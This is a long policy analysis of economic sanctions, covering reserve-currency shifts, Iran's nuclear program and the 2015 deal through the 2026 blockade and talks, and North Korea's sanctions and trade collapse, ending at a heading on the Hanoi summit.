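The figures mostly support the skeptics. In the International Monetary Fund's data, the dollar's share of the world's foreign-currency reserves fell from about 71 percent in 1999 to about 57 percent in the third quarter of 2025, but the decline began well before the United States made heavy use of financial sanctions. *The Stealth Erosion of Dollar Dominance* (Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell, 2022) found that only about a quarter of the shift went into renminbi. Most of the rest went into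 the currencies of smaller economies such as Canada, Australia and South Korea. These countries often join American sanctions, so a government that feared a freeze would be unlikely to choose their currencies. The renminbi's share of reserves was only about 2 percent in 2025, lower than in early 2022.

The dollar's role in payments has changed even less. In SWIFT's figures for 2025, the dollar accounted for roughly half of international payments by value and the renminbi for about 3 percent. The Bank for International Settlements found that the dollar was on one side of 89 percent of currency trades in April 2025, up slightly from three years earlier.

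These figures may miss the states that sanctions target. Payments that have moved to Chinese or Russian networks do not always appear in SWIFT's data, and the reserve shares leave out gold, of which central banks bought more than 1,000 tons a year from 2022 to 2024. In *Bucking the Buck* (2023), the political scientist Daniel McDowell found that governments under American sanctions, or afraid of them, try to reduce their use of the dollar. Russia sold most of its US Treasury bonds in the spring of 2018 and moved reserves into euros, renminbi and gold. When it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its reserves, most of it held in Europe, but they could not reach its renminbi or the gold it kept in Moscow.

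## Iran from the first UN sanctions to the 2015 nuclear deal

Iran was the first large economy to lose most of its access to foreign banking. Between 2006 and 2012, the UN, the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions in stages to make Iran stop enriching uranium. Over roughly the same period, Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to many thousands. In 2015 it agreed to strict limits on enrichment. In return, the governments negotiating with Iran lifted most of the sanctions and stopped asking it to give up enrichment altogether.

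### The program before sanctions

Foreign suppliers had been turning Iran away for decades. Western nuclear contracts worth about $10 billion lapsed after the 1979 revolution, and in the 1980s Iran tried and failed to buy reactors elsewhere. Iran told the IAEA that it then turned to the black market for enrichment technology (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council*, 2007). It acquired centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987, and between 1994 and 1996 it received equipment that Libya had ordered. It still struggled to make reliable centrifuges until the late 1990s. Foreign controls explain some of this delay, but Iran also had only three researchers on the project before 1993.

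In 2002 an exile group revealed the enrichment plant Iran was building at Natanz. Iran suspended enrichment the next year while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. In 2011 the IAEA reported credible evidence that Iran had also run an organized program of weapons research until the end of 2003. In March 2005 Iranian negotiators proposed to resume enrichment under limits, starting with 3,000 centrifuges. The Europeans, like the United States, wanted no enrichment in Iran and rejected the proposal. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who favored defiance, became president that August, and Iran began enriching again in early 2006.

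### Sanctions and centrifuges

The Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in July 2006. When Iran refused, the Council banned sales of nuclear and missile technology to it and froze the assets of people and firms involved in the programs. Resolutions in 2007 and 2008 banned Iranian arms exports and extended the asset freeze to more people and firms. In June 2010 the Council banned sales of tanks, warplanes and other heavy weapons to Iran.

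The United States and the EU then went much further. At the end of 2011, Congress extended its 2010 threat against foreign banks to those that paid Iran's central bank for oil, with exceptions for countries that kept cutting their purchases. A full EU embargo on Iranian oil took effect in July 2012.

| November | Main sanctions since the previous row | Centrifuges installed | Enriched uranium gas produced since 2007 (kg) | Oil exports that year (million barrels a day) |
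|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | None yet | 328 | – | – |
| 2007 | UN Resolutions 1737 and 1747 | 2,952 | Not yet measured | – |
| 2008 | UN Resolution 1803 | About 5,900 | 839 | – |
| 2009 | No new UN sanctions | 8,692 | 1,763 | – |
| 2011 | UN Resolution 1929, US law on foreign banks | About 9,400 | 4,922 | 2.6 |
| 2013 | US measures against the central bank, EU oil embargo | About 19,100 | 10,357 | Just under 1.3 |

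The nuclear figures come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2013) and its reports of 2006, 2007, 2009 and 2011, except for the 2008 centrifuge count, which is from World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Iran, Syria*. The gas is uranium hexafluoride, which is about two-thirds uranium by weight, and Iran had enriched the uranium in it to less than 5 percent. The oil figures come from *Under sanctions, Iran's crude oil exports have nearly halved in three years* (2015), by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency.

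Iran expanded its nuclear program most when the sanctions were harshest. It doubled its centrifuges between 2011 and 2013, and made more than half of its low-enriched uranium in those two years. The program grew more slowly between 2009 and 2011, but sabotage explains this at least as well as sanctions do. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly created by the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz around the start of 2010.

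Denying Iran access to foreign parts somewhat hindered its work on more advanced centrifuges. In 2002 and 2003, an Iranian contractor developing one could find most materials in Iran but not magnets, and suppliers canceled his orders for tens of thousands of them. Ten years later, Iran had installed 1,008 advanced centrifuges at Natanz but had not yet put uranium into any of them.

Two other steps worried foreign governments more than the totals did. In September 2009 Iran disclosed that it was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. It told the IAEA that it wanted a backup in case someone bombed Natanz, so threats of force had probably made the program harder to destroy. In February 2010 it began enriching some uranium to nearly 20 percent, officially as fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Reaching that level takes most of the work needed to produce weapons-grade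 uranium. But Iran converted much of this uranium into a solid form for reactor fuel. In May 2013 it had 182 kilograms left as gas, compared with the 240 to 250 needed for a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (2013). Iran seems to have deliberately stayed below that amount.

### The damage to the economy

Oil brought in about 80 percent of Iran's export earnings and 60 percent of the government's revenue, according to LobeLog's *Iran’s Oil Production At Lowest Since 1986*. Iran's oil and gas export revenue fell from $118 billion in the fiscal year ending in March 2012 to $63 billion the next year and $56 billion the year after, according to International Monetary Fund estimates quoted in the EIA's *Country Analysis Brief* (2014). Oil production fell by almost a quarter between 2011 and 2013. The EU had bought nearly 600,000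 barrels a day before its embargo, and its ban on insuring Iranian oil tankers also hurt Iran's sales elsewhere, because some Asian customers had to stop importing until they found other insurance. Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Nigeria and other producers replaced the missing oil, which made the embargo easier on buyers.

Iran's economy shrank by about 7.4 percent in 2012, according to *Sanction or Financial Crisis* (2019). The rial lost more than half its free-market value against the dollar in the year to October 2012, and annual inflation passed 40 percent in 2013. The economy grew again in 2014, by 4.6 percent, after an interim nuclear accord eased some of the sanctions.

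Iran's government was also mismanaging the economy, and economists have tried to estimate how much of the damage sanctions caused. Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, measured the intensity of sanctions by how much six leading newspapers covered them. After allowing for oil prices and growth abroad, they estimate that Iran would have grown by 4 to 5 percent a year since 1989 without sanctions, instead of the actual 3 percent. Their analysis leaves about 83 percent of the variation in growth unexplained. They also warn that they cannot separate the direct effect of sanctions from the corruption and waste that sanctions encourage.

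Other studies use a "synthetic control", a weighted average of countries that together tracked Iran before the sanctions. The gap that opens afterwards between this average and the real Iran is the estimated cost of the sanctions. Gharehgozli's *An estimation of the economic cost of recent sanctions on Iran* (2017) puts it at more than 17 percent of output between 2011 and 2014. Ghomi's *Who is afraid of sanctions* (2022) finds a peak of 19.1 percent four years after the 2012 measures. *Understanding Economic Sanctions on Iran* (2023), a survey of this research, argues that the method can largely separate the effects of sanctions from those of existing mismanagement if the comparison countries were about as badly governed as Iran. But the estimate also includes the cost of any new mistakes Iranian officials made after 2012.

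The choice of starting date also matters. Spruk (2026), in *Confrontation with the West and Long-Run Economic and Institutional Outcomes*, finds that Iran began to fall behind its synthetic twin soon after 2006, years before the oil sanctions. He attributes this to a wider confrontation that scared off investors. But Ahmadinejad had taken office in 2005, so Spruk's estimate may include damage from his economic policies.

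Together, the studies are strong evidence that sanctions caused most of the sudden slump in 2012, when Iran lost about a million barrels a day of oil exports. Sanctions also made inflation worse for a time, but it had long been high without them. By Laudati and Pesaran's figures, inflation averaged 21 percent a year under President Rafsanjani in the 1990s, when sanctions were light, and 18 percent under Ahmadinejad.

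The harm also fell largely on people with little influence over nuclear policy. Ghomi finds that the sanctions pushed young, illiterate, rural and minority households into poverty and left government employees unaffected. The state also lost money. One estimate in the 2023 survey is that sanctions cut Iran's military spending by about $9 billion a year from 2013 to 2015, but the government had found enough money for thousands of new centrifuges.

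### Secret talks in Oman

The sultan of Oman, who was on good terms with both the United States and Iran, offered to host secret talks between them. Officials from the two countries first met in Muscat in July 2012. In March 2013 William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a more senior American team there. He told the Iranians that the United States would consider letting Iran enrich uranium at home, within strict limits, as part of a final settlement. Ahmadinejad was still president, but Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, had authorized the talks.

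That June Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had been the chief nuclear negotiator in 2005 and had campaigned on getting sanctions lifted. In the three months after he took office in August, Iran installed only four more basic centrifuges at Natanz, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *UN Nuclear Watchdog* (2013). The secret meetings became more frequent and produced much of the interim accord that Iran signed in Geneva on 24 November 2013 with the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany.

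In the text, which the Arms Control Association published, the six powers accepted that a final deal would include a "mutually defined enrichment programme". For the time being, Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent and adding centrifuges. It also converted half of its gas enriched to 20 percent into reactor fuel and diluted the rest, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. Iran received about $7 billion in relief, but most of the oil and banking sanctions stayed in place during talks on a final deal.

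### The terms of the 2015 deal

The seven governments concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Iran repeated its pledge never to "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", according to the full text in USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015). The main limits, as Senator Joe Manchin's office and the Bipartisan Policy Center summarized them, were these:

| | Before the deal | Limit | Duration |
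|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Nearly 20 percent until the interim accord | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium gas | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Fordow | About 2,700 centrifuges | 1,044 centrifuges and no uranium | 15 years for the ban on uranium |
| Centrifuge type used for enrichment | Basic IR-1, with advanced models installed | IR-1 only | 10 years |

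Iran could start building advanced centrifuges for later use from the eighth year of the deal. It also agreed to remove the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak and fill it with concrete, because the original design would have produced plutonium suitable for weapons.

Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. If Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared site, a commission of the parties to the deal could order it to let the inspectors in, and the process could take no more than 24 days. Inspectors would also monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mines and mills for 25, making it hard to supply a secret plant.

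Sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the cuts. The EU dropped its oil embargo and most financial measures, and Iranian banks could return to SWIFT. The United States suspended its secondary sanctions on oil, banking and shipping, but kept its own trade embargo and its penalties over terrorism, human rights and missiles. The UN Security Council, which had endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, ended its earlier sanctions resolutions, subject to snapback. It kept restrictions on arms sales for up to five years and on missile technology for up to eight, both from October 2015.

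### Breakout time

American negotiators designed the deal's limits around breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not including the time to build the bomb itself. The Obama administration estimated breakout time at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it.

A rough calculation shows where these numbers come from. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium takes about 4,800 units starting from natural uranium, but only about 1,350 starting from uranium enriched to 3.5 percent. An IR-1 centrifuge does about 0.9 units a year. In 2013 Iran had plenty of low-enriched uranium and was running about 10,000 IR-1s, which together could do about 9,000 units a year. It therefore needed about two months to make 25 kilograms, plus time to rearrange the equipment.

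Under the deal, Iran's 5,060 centrifuges could perform about 4,550 separative work units a year. The 300 kilograms of gas it could keep contained only about a quarter of the low-enriched uranium needed for a bomb, so Iran would have to start from natural uranium for the rest. Enriching enough for a bomb would therefore take at least ten months, plus preparation. The limit on the stockpile mattered as well as the limit on centrifuges, because with a large stockpile even 5,060 centrifuges could have enriched enough in under four months.

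Such estimates depend heavily on which centrifuges one counts. Zarif (2012), in *The Iranian Nuclear Program*, a study for the American Enterprise Institute, calculated that the Fordow plant alone would need 4.3 months. The estimates also assume that Iran would use plants known to the inspectors, who would notice a breakout early.

### Why Iran agreed

Supporters of sanctions can point to the timing. Iran defied four rounds of UN sanctions that did not restrict its oil trade, and began to bargain seriously only after the United States and the EU targeted its oil. Rouhani won an election by promising sanctions relief, and Khamenei let him pursue it. Iran then gave up two-thirds of its centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium, which it is unlikely to have done without getting something in return.

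Critics reply that the demand changed as well. From 2006 the Security Council had insisted that Iran suspend enrichment, and economic pressure never persuaded it to do so. The interim accord came eight months after Burns signaled that the United States could accept some enrichment. Iran had offered to limit its program in 2005, before any UN sanctions and before it had a working plant. These critics argue that insisting on zero enrichment wasted eight years, during which Iran built the thousands of centrifuges it later traded away.

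It is unclear from the timing whether sanctions or the American concession produced the deal, because the oil embargo and the concession came within a year of each other. Iran's 2005 offer is good evidence that it would have accepted some limits without severe sanctions. But in that offer 3,000 centrifuges were a first stage, whereas in 2015 Iran accepted a ten-year ceiling. Sanctions probably affected how much Iran was willing to give up, while the American concession made an agreement possible. The program's growth contributed to that concession, since few American officials still believed that a country with 19,000 centrifuges would dismantle them all.

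The sanctions failed by the Security Council's original standard because Iran never stopped enriching. The United States and its partners instead negotiated limits that lengthened Iran's breakout time by at least nine months. Iran kept its scientists, its two enrichment plants and the ability to make more centrifuges. The limit on its centrifuges was due to expire in January 2026, and the limits on its enriched uranium stock and enrichment level in January 2031.

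## Iran after the United States left the deal

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, long before any of those limits expired. The IAEA had reported every quarter since January 2016 that Iran was within the limits on enrichment. Iran had twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, a reactor material, and corrected this by shipping some abroad. Trump's main objections were that the limits were temporary and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported. Two weeks later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve conditions Iran would have to meet to regain sanctions relief under a new agreement. They required much more of Iran than the 2015 deal had, including an end to all enrichment and a withdrawal from Syria.

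### Maximum pressure and Chinese buyers

The administration called its policy "maximum pressure". In November 2018 it brought back secondary sanctions on Iran's oil and banks but let eight governments keep buying some oil. It ended those exceptions in May 2019. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in the spring of 2018 to less than half a million by late 2019.

Exports then recovered, mostly because of China. Small independent refineries there have little American business to lose, so secondary sanctions deter them less than they deter China's large state oil companies. Tanker crews turned off their tracking signals and transferred cargoes between ships off Malaysia, and traders relabeled the oil as Malaysian. By 2023 Iran was exporting about 1.4 million barrels a day, roughly nine-tenths of it to China. President Biden had kept the oil sanctions but enforced them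 less strictly.

Trump revived maximum pressure in February 2025 with the stated aim of cutting Iran's oil exports to zero. The Treasury began penalizing Chinese refineries as well as ships and traders. Iran was still exporting around two million barrels a day before the American naval blockade of 2026, according to *The US Blockade of Iran Holds* (Brooks 2026).

### From 3.67 to 60 percent

Iran stayed within the nuclear limits for a year after the American withdrawal while it waited for European governments to make up for the lost trade. In July 2019 it began to exceed them in steps, as the IAEA reported.

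| Date | Highest enrichment level | Total enriched uranium (kg) | Enriched to 60 percent (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 3.67 percent | Within the limit of 203 | None |
| November 2019 | 4.5 percent | 372 | None |
| November 2021 | 60 percent | 2,490 | 18 |
| November 2022 | 60 percent | 3,674 | 62 |
| November 2023 | 60 percent | 4,487 | 128 |
| November 2024 | 60 percent | 6,604 | 182 |
| 13 June 2025 | 60 percent | 9,875 | 441 |

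These figures count only the weight of the uranium, so the deal's limit of 300 kilograms of gas appears as 203 kilograms. By the IAEA's standard, about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent is enough for one bomb if Iran enriches it further. By June 2025, Iran had enough for about ten bombs. Breakout time had fallen from a year to less than two weeks.

Events other than sanctions also contributed to this growth. The assassination of Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, led parliament to order a return to 20 percent enrichment, which began in January 2021. Iran started enriching to 60 percent that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. It sharply increased production of 60 percent enriched uranium again in December 2024, after the IAEA's board censured it for failing to cooperate with inspectors.

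Iran and the United States held five rounds of talks in the spring of 2025 and planned a sixth for 15 June. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards obligations, and Israel began bombing the next day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The campaign lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran then shut inspectors out of the bombed sites.

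### How snapback works

Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 deal, reversed the usual effect of the veto by making the Council vote on whether to keep sanctions lifted:

1. Any state in the deal could notify the Council that it believed Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the old sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
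3. If the resolution failed, the sanctions returned automatically.

A veto could therefore block only the resolution that would have protected Iran. Russia and China could vote for it, but they could not pass it over a veto by the United States, Britain or France. The Obama administration wanted this arrangement because it expected Russia to shield Iran in any later dispute.

The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected the attempt, mostly because it had already left the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in, started snapback by notifying the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so was due to expire. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not meet these conditions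 to their satisfaction.

On 19 September only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and nine votes were needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed. The sanctions returned on 27 September, along with the Council's earlier demand that Iran stop enriching uranium.

### Sanctions that Russia and China reject

Snapback restored the UN sanctions but could not make governments enforce them. According to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026), the restored measures freeze Iranian assets, ban arms deals and penalize missile development. They do not ban purchases of Iranian oil. The EU reinstated its own embargo on Iranian oil, but its members were buying hardly any, so pressure on Iran's main source of income still depended on American threats against Chinese firms.

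Russia and China say the UN sanctions no longer exist. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports Russia's argument that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear program. France replies that snapback had already restored the earlier resolutions, and that the UN secretary-general acknowledged this. The resolution's text supports France's position, because it requires only that a state in the deal believe Iran is in serious breach to trigger snapback. But no court can force Russia or China to accept that reading.

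Their refusal can block the committee that oversees the sanctions, because it works by consensus. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that the two governments again rejected the committee's legitimacy on 10 September 2026, which effectively blocked its work. A week later, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the panel of experts that was supposed to investigate violations. Eleven Council members voted for the proposal, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The Council had never approved the panel's members.

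The snapback mechanism kept a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but not from blocking the committee and experts needed to enforce them. The Associated Press reports that France, Germany, Britain and the United States could set up their own monitoring team. That team could publish evidence of violations but could not force a Chinese port to inspect cargo.

### War, a waiver and a blockade

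Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for oil leaving the Persian Gulf. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). The United States began blockading Iranian shipping that month.

In June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding. Xinhua dates the signing to 18 June, while Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) gives 14 June. The memorandum's text, as given in Ynet's *What's in the US-Iran deal?* (2026), allowed the governments 60 days, extendable by agreement, to negotiate a final deal. The United States would lift the blockade within 30 days and help arrange a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion. Iran would let commercial ships through the strait and, at a minimum, dilute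 its enriched uranium.

The United States also promised to end all sanctions, including those of the UN, but only on a schedule to be agreed in the final deal. Until then it would waive some of its own, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). It could not end the UN sanctions alone, because formally ending them would take a Security Council resolution that Britain or France could veto. Russia and China maintain that no UN sanctions remain in force.

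On 22 June the Treasury issued a waiver that let Iran sell oil and receive payment until 21 August. The two sides immediately disagreed about what else they had settled. *After first talks US waives oil sanctions against Iran* (Gulf Times, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance said Iran had agreed to readmit inspectors, while Iran's foreign ministry said the country had made no new nuclear commitments. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, announced the release of some frozen assets, but Vance described a plan in which the United States and Qatar would control the money and Iran could spend it on American corn, soy and wheat.

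On 13 July, three weeks after issuing the waiver, the United States reimposed the blockade to cut off Iran's oil sales as the deal broke down. Liu and Chen (2026) reported in *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites* that offers of Iranian crude to Chinese buyers had fallen and prices had jumped by late August. Gnana (2026) reported the drop in Chinese purchases the same month in *China’s Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war*. In November, Brooks argued that the blockade was still holding, citing as evidence that China's total crude imports were about two million barrels a day below their prewar level, the amount Iran used to export. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the trouble in the strait also disrupted China's purchases from other Gulf producers.

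The 60 days ended on 17 August without a final deal. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. It had left this step open in June 2025 because reporting the noncompliance required a separate resolution (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Later in September, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association.

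In late September Iran proposed a plan to end the fighting and reopen the Strait of Hormuz in seven days (ABC News, *Where things stand after Iran's new pitch for a deal*, 2026). Trump rejected it (Al-Monitor, *Iran stands firm on Hormuz plan after US rejection*, 2026). By November Iran was offering to reopen the strait within two days if the United States met its conditions (AFP, *Iran calls on US to meet its demands to end war*, 2026). It wanted the blockade lifted and the oil waiver restored before it discussed nuclear limits. American officials wanted any deal to settle the nuclear issue from the start.

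On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal because "we've got their money", and he moved Vance to domestic issues (Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026)). On 21 November Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled over the enriched uranium. In an interview reported on 6 December, Araghchi said Iran was still willing to negotiate, but only if the United States first met seven demands or took steps to build trust.

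### Will relief come, and will it last?

A government gives up part of a weapons program only if it expects sanctions relief to be worth more than what it gives up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran's leaders value relief at 10 a year and their enriched uranium at 50. If they expect relief to last ten years, it is worth 100 to them and they should accept. If they expect the next American president to end it after three years, it is worth only 30 and they should refuse.

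Iran is more likely to agree to a concession it can reverse. Suppose Iran gains 10 a year from sanctions relief and loses 5 a year from limits on its centrifuges, which it can drop when sanctions return. If the deal lasts three years, Iran gains 30 and loses 15. The 2015 deal partly worked this way. Iran put most of its centrifuges in storage, and it rebuilt its program after the United States left. But if foreign firms also expect the deal to collapse, they will do less business with Iran. If relief brings in only half the expected trade, Iran gains 15 over the three years and breaks even.

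Many firms did hold back between 2016 and 2018, as HSBC had said it would. Oil exports recovered quickly because buyers could start and stop easily, but investment, which takes years to pay off, stayed low. Iran's government had hoped for as much as $50 billion a year in foreign investment but received about $5 billion in 2017, according to UN trade figures. Iran's airlines ordered well over a hundred Boeing and Airbus jets but had received only three, all from Airbus, when the American sanctions returned. The French oil company Total signed a large gas contract in 2017 but had spent less than €40 million on it by May 2018. Total said then that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing. Corruption and Iran's poorly regulated banks also put investors off, so more reliable American promises would not have solved the whole problem.

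In a 2019 commentary for CNAS, Miller proposes three remedies. Presidents should consult Congress more closely and perhaps give it a chance to vote a deal down. They should speed up sanctions relief, for instance with government export credits and clearer rules for firms. They should also be willing to lift some sanctions imposed for other reasons if that secures nuclear limits. The second proposal fits the evidence from 2016 to 2018 best. The first is less convincing because Congress had a chance to reject the Iran deal in 2015, but opponents failed to block it and the next president left it anyway.

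When Iran negotiated with the Biden administration in 2021 and 2022, it asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave a revived deal, and Biden could not give one. In September 2023, the United States let $6 billion of Iranian oil money move from South Korea to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, American officials agreed with Qatar to keep Iran from using the money. Iran therefore had reason to be wary in 2026, when Vance proposed that the United States and Qatar again control its money.

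Supporters of maximum pressure reject much of this explanation and argue that the United States eased the pressure before it could work. Iran's largest nuclear advances came after Trump lost the 2020 election, and its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew while it was earning money from oil sales to China. A government that expects its opponent to lose an election or stop enforcing sanctions has good reason to wait.

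The timing lends this argument some support. But Iran made no nuclear concession in 2019 and 2020, when its oil exports were at their lowest, and it had already broken several of the deal's limits. Its exports were also low before the 2013 interim accord, but by then the United States had signaled that it could accept some enrichment. Pompeo offered nothing similar. Longer or stricter pressure might have produced a narrower deal, but it is hard to see why it would have made Iran accept all twelve demands.

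Each side now doubts the other's promises. Trump told reporters on 1 November that the Iranians "make a deal and then they back out". Raz Zimmt, an Israeli specialist on Iran quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks progress, but nuclear disputes remain*, sees a deadlock because each side wants something permanent in return for something it could take back. The United States wants action on the enriched uranium and offers to lift the blockade and some sanctions, which it could reimpose. Iran wants its frozen money and offers to reopen the strait, which it could close again.

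### What the use of force implies

The attacks show that sanctions had not achieved what Israel and the United States wanted. In June 2025 Iran was still enriching uranium to 60 percent, and both governments chose to bomb rather than wait longer. The blockade also shows how limited the effect of the oil sanctions had become. Iran was still selling oil freely to China under renewed maximum pressure until the naval blockade sharply cut those sales.

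Sanctions might still have been able to limit the program. Iran observed the main limits of the 2015 deal while it was receiving sanctions relief, and began to exceed them a year after the United States withdrew. Israel's attack in June 2025 does not prove that the alternatives had run out. It came two days before the next round of talks, and Israel had opposed the 2015 deal even though Iran was complying with it. An attacker may act because its enemy looks unusually weak, whatever sanctions have achieved.

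Military attacks have not settled the nuclear problem either. They destroyed enrichment plants, which sanctions had never done, but inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent since the first attack. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency told its members that it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters. The agency also reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where it believes Iran stores much of the uranium. If Iran and the United States agree on new limits, inspectors will first have to establish what nuclear material and enrichment facilities Iran still has.

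## North Korea: sanctions, evasion and outside backers

IAEA inspectors last worked in North Korea in April 2009, when the government expelled them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) estimates that by January 2026 the country had assembled about 60 nuclear warheads and had enough fissile material for at least 90. It built this arsenal under the widest sanctions the UN Security Council had imposed since the embargo on Iraq. Russia and China voted for all of these sanctions but gradually stopped enforcing many of them.

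### The program before UN sanctions

The United States banned nearly all trade with North Korea when the Korean War began in 1950, so it had little trade left to cut off when a nuclear reactor started up at Yongbyon in 1986. In June 1994 the United States proposed UN sanctions to stop North Korea from making plutonium there, and North Korea answered that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. That October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework instead. North Korea froze its plutonium production under inspection, and the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors.

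The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. North Korea left the NPT and resumed making plutonium. It tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, while its dispute over Banco Delta Asia was still unsettled. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on the country five days later.

### From weapons parts to coal and oil

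The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on North Korea* lists nine major sanctions resolutions, all adopted unanimously. Each followed a nuclear test, a satellite launch or the test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can fly more than 5,500 kilometers.

| What North Korea did | Council's response | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | Resolution 1718, 14 October | Bans trade in heavy weapons and sales of nuclear and missile goods and luxuries |
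| Second nuclear test, 25 May 2009 | 1874, 12 June | Bans nearly all arms trade, sets up a panel of experts |
| Satellite launch, December 2012, and third nuclear test, 12 February 2013 | 2087, January 2013, and 2094, 7 March | Restricts banking and bulk cash |
| Fourth nuclear test, January 2016, and satellite launch | 2270, 2 March | Requires cargo inspections, bans aviation fuel |
| Fifth nuclear test, 9 September 2016 | 2321, 30 November | Caps coal exports, bans copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
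| First two ICBM tests, July 2017 | 2371, 5 August | Bans coal, iron, lead and seafood exports and any additional workers abroad |
| Sixth nuclear test, 3 September 2017 | 2375, 11 September | Bans textile exports, caps refined oil at 2 million barrels a year |
| ICBM test, 29 November 2017 | 2397, 22 December | Cuts the refined oil cap to 500,000 barrels, caps crude at 4 million, expels workers within two years |

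For the first ten years, the UN Security Council mostly tried to deny North Korea weapons, parts and the means to pay for them. From late 2016 it targeted the country's general income. It first capped sales of coal, the largest export, at about $400 million a year, then banned them in August 2017. The United States claimed that the August resolution would cost North Korea more than $1 billion a year, though some experts doubted it. The Council banned sales of textiles, another major export, in September.

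The final cap on refined oil was about a ninth of what the United States thought North Korea had been importing. The crude oil cap of 4 million barrels was much looser, since China was already sending roughly that much through a pipeline. By the time these measures took effect, North Korea had tested six nuclear devices and a missile that could probably reach the American mainland.

### The collapse of recorded trade

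North Korea publishes no trade statistics, so South Korean agencies estimate them, largely from its trading partners' records. Exports fell 37 percent in 2017 as China began to enforce the sanctions strictly, according to DW's *N. Korean GDP contracted by 3.5 percent in 2017*. They fell another 86 percent in 2018, according to The Japan Times (2019). The later figures below come from Asia Economy's *Last Year North Korea's Foreign Trade Volume Reached 3.24 Billion USD* and Jeong's *North Korea's Foreign Trade Fell 73.4% Year-on-Year Last Year*.

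| Year | Exports ($ billion) | Imports ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.77 | 3.8 | 5.55 |
| 2018 | 0.24 | 2.60 | 2.84 |
| 2019 | 0.28 | 2.97 | 3.24 |
| 2020 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

China accounted for almost 96 percent of this trade in 2018, the South China Morning Post reported, so China was mostly responsible for the collapse. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North Korean economy shrank by 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1 percent in 2018, its worst year since 1997, although drought contributed. Even so, Maeil Business Newspaper found the economy steadier than expected, partly because Chinese tourism and investment increased.

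Imports fell much less than exports. In 2018 North Korea bought almost $2.4 billion more than it sold, and it must have covered the difference with savings, credit or income that does not appear in customs records.

### What Kim asked for in Hanoi

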